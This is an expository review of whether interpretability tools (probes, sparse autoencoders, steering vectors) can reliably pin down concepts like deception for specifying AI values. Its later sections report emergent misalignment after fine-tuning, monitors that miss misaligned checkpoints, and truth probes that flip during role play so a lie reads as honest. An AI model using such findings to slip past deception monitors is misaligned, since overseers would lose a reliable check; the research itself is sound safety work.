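An exchange about marriage under Wentworth's post shows that people can agree on the facts and still use different concepts. Yudkowsky had listed "marriage", with "apple" and "gluon", as a concept that doesn't depend on the internal workings of the mind using it. Another reader disagreed, writing that after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest might say the couple were never married, while he would say they were. He and the priest could agree about every ceremony and document and still draw the boundary differently.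 If the same is true of consent, the theorem might guarantee that each person can express the other's concept, but it doesn't determine which of the two an AI should use.

Yudkowsky worries about concepts that depend on the mind using them. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours for purely predictive matters such as electrons, less so for actions, and least for what he calls reflective concepts. His example is "easy to understand", which might match nothing in an AI's thinking because ease isn't a feature of the environment and the AI may have no such thing as effort. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Honesty may be partly reflective too, because whether a charge in the small print is misleading depends on what human readers find easy to notice. One reader replied that an observer could learn to predict what an alien species finds easy without being anything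 like it. That seems right, and a system trained on enormous amounts of human writing has plenty to learn from. But the AI would then hold the concept as a fact about people, and might represent it less accurately than the concepts it uses for its own purposes.

Even a concept that meets every condition could be hard to find. Critics have pointed out that Wentworth's results are about information and leave out how a mind encodes it. For example, a cryptographic function can scramble a message so that the output still determines the message, but nobody could recover it in practice. The 2025 theorem addresses some of their other complaints, such as the reliance on proof sketches and infinite limits, but not this one. It shows that A is a function of B, but not that the function is simple, let alone a weighted sum that a probe could compute.

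### Comparing what models learn

Wentworth and Lorell also give everyday evidence that concepts converge. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a fairly good idea of what a word might refer to. This is good evidence about humans, who have similar brains, but weaker evidence about machines. The best-known claim about machines is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

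Testing this takes some care, because two models' activations can't be compared number by number. One model may use 1,000 numbers per layer and another 4,000, and no entry in the first corresponds to any particular entry in the second. Researchers therefore give both models the same items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other, and compare how the items relate to each other. A common measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, take the k items closest to it in model X and the k closest in model Y, and count the overlap:

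score = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two lists usually share six items, the score is 0.6. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the models' similarities across all pairs of items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size distorts these scores in two ways, through width and depth. If a layer has d dimensions and the test uses n items, the chance score on a global measure grows roughly as d/n, so wide layers look similar even when they are unrelated. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its expected chance value for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky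 match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Their correction is to shuffle the pairing between photographs and captions many times, repeat the whole comparison each time (including the search for the best layers), and see what scores arise by chance. If c is a high cut-off among these scores, the corrected score is

max{ (observed − c) / (1 − c), 0 }

The correction lowers an observed score of 0.30 with a cut-off of 0.10 to 0.22. Once it was applied, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances to those neighbours differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

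You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures depend on distances or similar quantities. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. It joins all n items with the shortest possible network of n − 1 links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. On this measure, too, alignment between vision and language models survived the correction and generally grew with model size. They then discounted each shared neighbour or link by how much the models disagreed about its length:

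weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the two rescaled distances, and a smaller τ is stricter. At both scales, alignment weakened and the advantage of larger models shrank as τ fell. The same pattern appeared with a different distance measure and with models of video and text.

However, the strict settings penalize even tiny differences. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model still gets a weight of 0.5. At τ = 0.01, a 1% difference lowers the weight to 0.37, and You and colleagues also test τ = 0.0001. Models with broadly similar geometry would fail at that level, so these results are evidence against the models sharing an exact geometry, but the models could still share a rough one.

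The two papers make it more plausible that different models group the world in similar ways. They give less support for reusing a direction or cut-off from one model in another, because those depend on the specific numbers inside each model. The scores are also averages over many items, so they could be high even if the models disagreed about deception. For example, every model may place an honest request for more time to pay rent close to a false claim to have paid it, because both messages are about rent. Some of the convergence may also come from shared factors such as training data and objectives, which Gröger and colleagues note is how earlier work explains it. An AI that learned mostly from its own experiments would share fewer of these factors.

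Comparisons between models and people are harder to interpret. Researchers have extended this kind of analysis to biological vision, but Gröger and colleagues cite findings that the choice of similarity measure can change which models appear most brain-like. They also warn that fitting a model's many dimensions to brain recordings can make the match look closer than it is. Even a sound result about vision would not show whether a model's concept of consent matches a person's.

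### Too many natural concepts

Charlie Steiner (2022) argues in *Take 4*, a short post on alignment, that a problem could remain even if the hypothesis is true and human moral concepts are natural. People talk about one another in different ways in different contexts, and more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If none of these concepts is natural, the engineer can't be confident that she and the AI mean the same thing. But if one is natural, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even shade into one another. The structure of the world would then narrow down the candidates, but not as far as the plan requires, so engineers would have to choose their examples more carefully and be stricter about what counts as a good result.

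One published reply is that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more learning methods favour it and if it is easier to locate in an efficient model of the world. On this view, an AI would tend to learn the most natural concept in the cluster, which might be a minimal one that captures what all the versions of "human values" share. A reader objected that this seems to concede the point, since the AI would learn something other than the values people want it to have. The author thought optimising the minimal concept would still be safe, but gave no argument. This isn't obvious, because what the versions share might include nothing about some important trade-offs. For example, nearly every account of human values counts suffering as bad, but accounts differ on how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

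A comment on *Take 4* suggests that natural abstractions may only need to work for one narrow technical task, which the AI completes without strange side effects before shutting down safely. This less ambitious goal requires fewer concepts, although "strange side effects" also has several natural readings.

The same difficulty affects the deception readout in the rule about third parties. A court's concept of honesty might forbid only false statements. A friend's might also forbid misleading omissions, and a negotiator's might permit bluffing about how much one is willing to pay. An AI that has read enough human writing has probably learned all three. If every labelled example is a plain lie or a plain truth, all three fit the labels equally well. They imply different labels when the tenant asks for a longer lease without mentioning that he is about to lose his job, so the engineer needs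 to include cases like that one and decide for herself how to label them.

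## Do interpretability tools find the same concepts twice?

Even if an AI's concepts match ours, an engineer still has to find them, and a tool that produces a different list each time isn't much use. She can test an SAE for this by training a second one on the same network and data with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. Any disagreement between the two lists must then come from the tool.

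*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the open language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features. On the smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%.

Features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature exactly one partner and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder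 direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

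### Features that come back and features that don't

The average reappearance probability of about 0.75 that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 comes from 96 SAEs. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for a match to each of its features in the other 95, counting any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

p̂ = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

A feature with matches in 76 of the other runs gets a score of 0.8. Scores vary widely around the average. Roughly 52% of the features were "stable" in the paper's terms, meaning they returned in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were "unstable", meaning they returned in at most 5%.

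The average p̂ is also the expected share of one SAE's features that have a match in another, so 0.75 is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. The models and dictionary sizes differ, but the definition of a match probably matters too, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports both measures for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a match by decoder direction, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter test.

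To see which features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word-piece when using that reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of word-pieces, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the predictions far more.

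Stable features also tend to have more meaningful descriptions. An unstable feature might respond to words beginning with "Tro", and a stable one to words expressing uncertainty. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. This is mildly encouraging for value specification, which needs concepts like honesty rather than spelling patterns. But most of the published examples of stable features concern particular words and phrases, which are far less abstract than a concept like deceiving a third party.

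### Two descriptions of one plane

Two SAEs can learn different features and still describe the same part of the network. Suppose a network represents deceptive replies in a plane, with false statements along one axis and misleading omissions along the other. One SAE learns these axes as its features, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Another learns the diagonals, c = (0.71, 0.71) and d = (0.71, −0.71). Here c measures deception of either kind, and d measures how far a reply relies on false statements rather than omissions. The first SAE describes a reply at (3, 1) as 3a + 1b, and the second describes it as 2.83c + 1.41d. Both are correct. (SAE features can't be negative, so the second SAE would need an extra feature opposite d for replies that mostly mislead by omission.)

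In two dimensions, the cosine between a diagonal and its nearest axis is 0.71, which barely counts as a match. In four dimensions, the equivalent change of axes lowers every cosine to 0.5 or less, so none of the features would count as matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this can happen by generating data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, even though the subspace the SAEs learned for them was clearly more similar across seeds than chance would predict. So a feature's failure to reappear doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

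Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the subspace spanned by one run's unstable features also fits those of other runs well. But this subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of 768 for the whole layer. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so some overlap is unavoidable. The result suggests that SAEs divide a shared region differently, but it doesn't identify a small subspace that an engineer could label "deception". They also acknowledge that some unstable features may arise in other ways.

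### How dictionary size changes the features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a network's true features, as researchers once hoped. They call a list of features "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its items can't be broken down further.

In one experiment, researchers added features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE must have been missing information, such as a counterpart to a feature for the phrase "make sure". Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information that the smaller SAE already had.

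A larger dictionary often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. But it can also merge features. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use only one at a time. Training rewards using fewer features at once, so it favours a single "blue square" feature even though this adds no information.

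To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt 49,152 features from 2,304 parts, using about four for each, but the reconstructions explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. Many features in large dictionaries are therefore partly composite, but it isn't clear how completely they break down.

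In the tenant's case, a small dictionary might contain "deception" and "rent", while a large one might contain "lying about rent" and thousands of other specific kinds of lie. The engineer's choice of dictionary size would then affect whether the network seems to have a general concept of deception.

A broad feature can also stop responding to some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty when one feature is a special case of another.

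Suppose a model represents every lie about rent as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ for deception in general and f₂ for lies about rent. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs the lie as f₁ + f₂, with a total activity of 2. But its rent-lie feature could instead point along f₁ + f₂, while the general feature stays at zero. The reconstruction is equally good, but the total activity falls to √2, about 1.41. The general feature would still track deception on every other example, so a readout built on it could pass most tests and still miss every lie about rent.

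Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption causes most of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption increases with longer training, but their SAEs agreed more when trained for longer.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude is reducible because the two are roughly independent, and so is a feature for dog breeds, because a dog normally has only one breed.

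The days of the week seem to pass. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they lie in order around a circle, and day k sits near

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

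Two SAE features would be enough to span the plane of such a circle, but both would usually have to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many features spaced around the circle, and SAEs trained with different seeds might space them differently. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping features with similar directions and examining the space that each group spans.

Even after finding the plane, researchers disagree about what some points in it mean. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about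 as far as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle also barely changed the hour the model predicted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. An engineer would need to run similar tests before treating a position between "honest" and "deceptive" as a degree of deception.

### Why a good description is not enough

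Researchers usually check a feature by having a language model describe it and then testing whether the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models.

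This can happen because even a random network responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues instead gave the network fresh noise for each word, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that features from the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random networks still responded to only one or a few. A "deception" feature could therefore score highly just because it responds to words like "fraud".

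Whether features reappear is a better check here than how well their descriptions score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but feature descriptions could still score highly.

Even a feature that reappears may behave differently in the new SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image-processing network, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the effects on the output. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

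A cheaper test compares what the two features add at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their patterns of activity agree, and r is the ratio of their strengths. An error of 0.25 or less predicts a pass, and this prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. But at c = 0.7, the usual cut-off for calling two features the same, the error can't fall below 0.51, even when both are active in exactly the same places. That cut-off is therefore too loose to show that one feature can replace the other. Li tested only vision networks, with SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models.

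### Attempted repairs

| Change | Measured gain in stability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, with a ReLU SAE that penalises total activity (Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2) | Unstable features fall from 9.8% to 0.3% | Explained variance falls from 0.892 to 0.833 |
| Replace TopK with JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature (same study) | Unstable features fall from 11.8% to 3.8% at equal explained variance | About 93 features active at a time instead of 80 |
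| Train for longer (same study) | Unstable features level off at about 8% | Up to 10 billion word-pieces of training |
| Penalise large weights (Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M) | Strictly shared features rise from under 2% to about 35% of those still in use | About 90% of features drop out of use |

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Its descriptions scored slightly better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing or changing specific information. The method requires several SAEs to start from, and some of the chosen features became less reproducible during that training.

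The weight penalty's gains are harder to interpret. With 40 features active at a time, the penalty left about 1,700 of 16,384 features in use. If 35% of these are shared, that is about 600 features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore rises much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

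They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty, up from 6.3%. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8%.

### Which unit should a specification name?

An engineer could train one SAE and freeze it, and it would then give the same readout for the same input until further training changed the network. But its features would still depend on the random seed used to train it, which gives her reason to doubt that a feature is the network's own concept and that its label will hold in cases she hasn't checked.

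If she names a single feature, she can inspect it easily and find it without labelled examples. She can reduce the risk by training several SAEs and keeping only features that recur and have the same effect when removed. This takes more computation and would discard a concept that each SAE represents with different axes. It also may not protect her from absorption. Training rewards absorption in every run, so a stable feature could miss the same cases each time.

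A rule that uses a whole subspace doesn't depend on the choice of axes within it. In the sketch above, the reply at (3, 1) is √10 from the origin whichever SAE describes it, so a rule based on that distance gives the same result. But the distance doesn't distinguish a false statement from a misleading omission. If the engineer wants to treat them differently, she needs labelled examples to find the right directions within the plane. A large subspace will also contain much that has nothing to do with deception.

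A supervised probe needs no dictionary, and refitting it with the same labels and a standard method should give the same result. It may also lose little accuracy. A large 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, cited by Jedryszek and Crook, found no consistent advantage for probes built on SAE features over probes built on raw activations. But a probe depends entirely on its labels, and it may fit its training conditions too closely. Engels and colleagues trained one probe for the weekday circle on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and another within the plane that the SAE had found there. They scored how strongly an intervention pushed the answer towards the intended day, with lower scores meaning a stronger push. On layer 8, the ordinary probe did better, at −2.58 against −2.01. Two layers earlier, it had almost no effect (0.03), while the probe in the SAE's plane still scored −2.32. For this more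 robust probe, the SAE supplied the plane and the labels fixed where each day lay in it.

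## Does a specification survive further learning?

Training a model further can affect the readout from a probe or a group of features in two ways. In the earlier toy example, honest replies average (1, 1), deceptive replies average (3, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 0) marks any reply that scores above 2 as deceptive. Training might rotate the direction that separates the two groups. After a rotation of 30 degrees, deceptive replies average about (2.73, 2), so the probe scores the groups at 1 and 2.73 instead of 1 and 3, and still tells them apart. Training might instead leave the direction unchanged but shift every reply along it. If both groups move by (1.2, 0), the probe ranks replies as well as before but marks the average honest reply as deceptive. A shift like this could mean that the model has become more deceptive, or only that the scale has moved.

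### Probes on a retrained model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the same base model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. Many of the harmless test prompts contained alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), so a probe couldn't do well just by detecting such words.

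The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled model: rotation, change in AUC | Chat model: rotation, change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
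| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes still worked almost as well. If rotation by an angle θ were the only source of loss, and each group formed a round cloud, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the groups. That predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe's output changes only with movement along its weight vector, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect it. Another 38 directions, built from unrelated labels, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

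The cut-offs held up less well. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. The ranking had changed little, so training had probably shifted the scores upwards. This would matter for the formula about third parties, which uses the actual value of the deception readout and not just how it ranks replies.

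Steering vectors seem to lose more effectiveness than probes do. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors trained to improve a model's maths. Vectors taken from an instruction-tuned or maths-tuned model gave the related base model between 28% and 74% of the improvement it got from vectors trained on the base model itself.

The longest comparison concerns persona vectors (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025), which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activations over the second set of replies from those over the first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the initial training of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The vectors appeared within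 the first 0.22% of that training. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final direction, an angle of roughly 73 degrees, yet they could still steer the finished chat model.

This continuity is impressive but has exceptions. In a second model, Apertus-8B, early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect on the finished chat model. The content of the trait also changed. In OLMo-3, the replies researchers used to compute the "evil" vector became more sadistic early in training. If an engineer had attached a penalty to the "evil" vector at that stage, the vector would still have worked, but the concept it stood for would have changed slightly.

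Other kinds of training can change a model's representations more. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, changes the basis of the representation space as well as how active its features are. Penalizing departures from the original representations largely prevented the change in basis.

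### Counting the features that changed

A probe follows one concept at a time. To survey many at once, researchers train a crosscoder, a dictionary like an SAE's, on two models together. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a crosscoder for a base model and its chat version, which gives each feature one direction in each model. A feature counts as new in the chat model if its base direction has zero length, and as shared if both directions have substantial length.

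These counts are uncertain because a crosscoder can label a feature as new when the base model represents the same concept through a combination of other features. The training penalty is the same for both descriptions. A crosscoder can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that narrow fine-tuning alters activations rarely and slightly, so when only a few dictionary features can be active at a time, they are used for what the models share. The method reserves part of the dictionary for differences and trains the crosscoder to reconstruct them.

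The counts also depend on a cut-off. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures. It scored each feature from 0 to 1 by the relative lengths of its two directions, and counted the 18,940 features between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version usually produces three distinct groups of scores, but here the groups ran together, so a different cut-off would have given a different count.

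Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided matching features altogether. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from a small Qwen model and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on maths, then used it to read 13 checkpoints. The drift of a feature f is the change in its average activity:

Δ_f = average activity at the end − average activity at the start

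Only about ten features changed much, mostly in late layers. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the delimiters around formulas. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less, so this short training had mainly taught the model to format answers it could already find.

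Results for fine-tuning on examples are similar. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 7% and 27% of SAE features shifted at all, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. The features that grew stronger under harmful training included those for manipulation and for requests to bypass a model's restrictions. A small overall drift can therefore still undermine a specification if it affects the concepts that the specification uses.

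### When the model moves and the direction stays

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of a shift along a direction. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

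One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and that fine-tuning moves it towards a malicious one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Before any harmful training, the differences from four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, fell in strongly overlapping subspaces.

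Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. For this one model, there is strong evidence that the structure existed before fine-tuning and helps cause misaligned answers. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

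If the direction stays put, an engineer can use it to follow what training does to the model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fixed directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, in four models before fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction d:

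shift = (average activation now − average activation before) · d

They fitted a predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. On datasets not used in the fitting, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. The combination of traits mattered. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%.

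The predictor was less reliable when the training method changed. Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. When they applied it to models whose weights had all been updated in training, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old cut-off. Tsatsos's probes also preserved ordering better than scale. The predictor failed on models that were misaligned from the start.

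The training method can even change which way a model shifts. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a larger Qwen model on the insecure code both ways. Low-rank LoRA moved it towards the misalignment direction and produced 3.4% misaligned answers. Updating all the weights moved it slightly away and produced 0.3%. So an engineer can't tell from the training data alone which way a model will move.

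Steering against the shift during training does not always prevent it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The weights may have changed to compensate for the steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, describes the opposite method. Developers add the persona vector during training to supply the trait, so that training builds less of it into the weights.

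### The same weights in a new conversation

A readout can also change its meaning without further training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few inverted answers, the probe classified the false answers as true. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it would track whether an answer was factually true, not whether the model was supposed to give it.

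The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the script had the model gradually claim to be conscious. In another, it had the model describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. The probe still classified answers about basic science correctly, but its classifications of answers about the conversation's topic flipped. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the role changed. The effect was much weaker with a science-fiction story and in conversations with a small 4B model.

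Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, the direction could mean something like "true according to the present speaker", which matches "true" in ordinary questions but differs from it in role play. They tested only a few conversations and measured the activations after the model had been given an answer. Still, a specification that relied on this direction could fail. If a tenant asks an assistant to play a ruthless negotiator, a previously accurate probe might classify a lie about the rent as honest.

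They also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for vectors meant to make a model acknowledge cues that may have influenced its answer. Vectors from any of its datasets worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, even when they had no effect on the data they came from. Success depended mainly on which dataset a vector was applied to, so testing it on the dataset it came from could overstate or understate how well it works elsewhere.

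### When the goal's own terms disappear

In all these experiments, people already knew which prompts were harmful or which answers were true. The problem is harder when an AI learns something that makes the old labels unclear.

A standard example is an agent told to maximise the amount of diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice. The agent's model of the world treats carbon as a basic kind of thing. When the agent learns nuclear physics, its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no "carbon", so its goal no longer refers to anything in the model it uses to plan.

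A physicist would answer that carbon is any atom with six protons. That is a good translation, but it involves an extra decision. Some carbon atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and these slowly decay into nitrogen. Someone who wanted a durable diamond might exclude them, while someone who wanted a jewel wouldn't care. The original definition doesn't settle whether to count them, because the people who wrote it didn't know there was a choice.

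de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to make such translations automatically. Suppose the agent has a utility function U, which gives a value to every state in its old model. The method looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The value of a new state is then

U_new(state) = U(φ(state))

If a new state only partly matches several old ones, φ gives a probability for each, and the new value is the average.

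In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map back, written φ⁻¹, and asks each model to imitate the other. Let T be the matrix that gives the effect of an action and A the matrix that gives what the agent sees in each state, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. A good pair of maps makes

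T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀φ

for every action, and likewise in the opposite direction. In words, the agent should get roughly the right prediction if it translates its position into the old model, makes the move there and translates the result back. A computer starts from random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total error.

The best of ten attempts matched both ends of the corridor correctly. The second and fourth new cells matched the second and third old ones, respectively. The new middle cell matched each of those two old cells with probability about one half. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

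The match is only approximate. A step to the right from the new middle cell leads to the fourth cell, but the agent's translated prediction gives this only a 36% chance and gives a 50% chance of reaching the end, because the old corridor is shorter. This error does no harm here, since the goal concerns an end that the agent can see.

If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implies that the middle is half as good. The number comes from de Blanc's choice of error measure, which gives equal weight to mistakes about movement and mistakes about observation. The search also stopped at several different solutions, and he kept the one with the lowest error. These choices make no difference when the goal is about the end cells, but they partly determine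 the agent's new goal when the original is about a cell in between.

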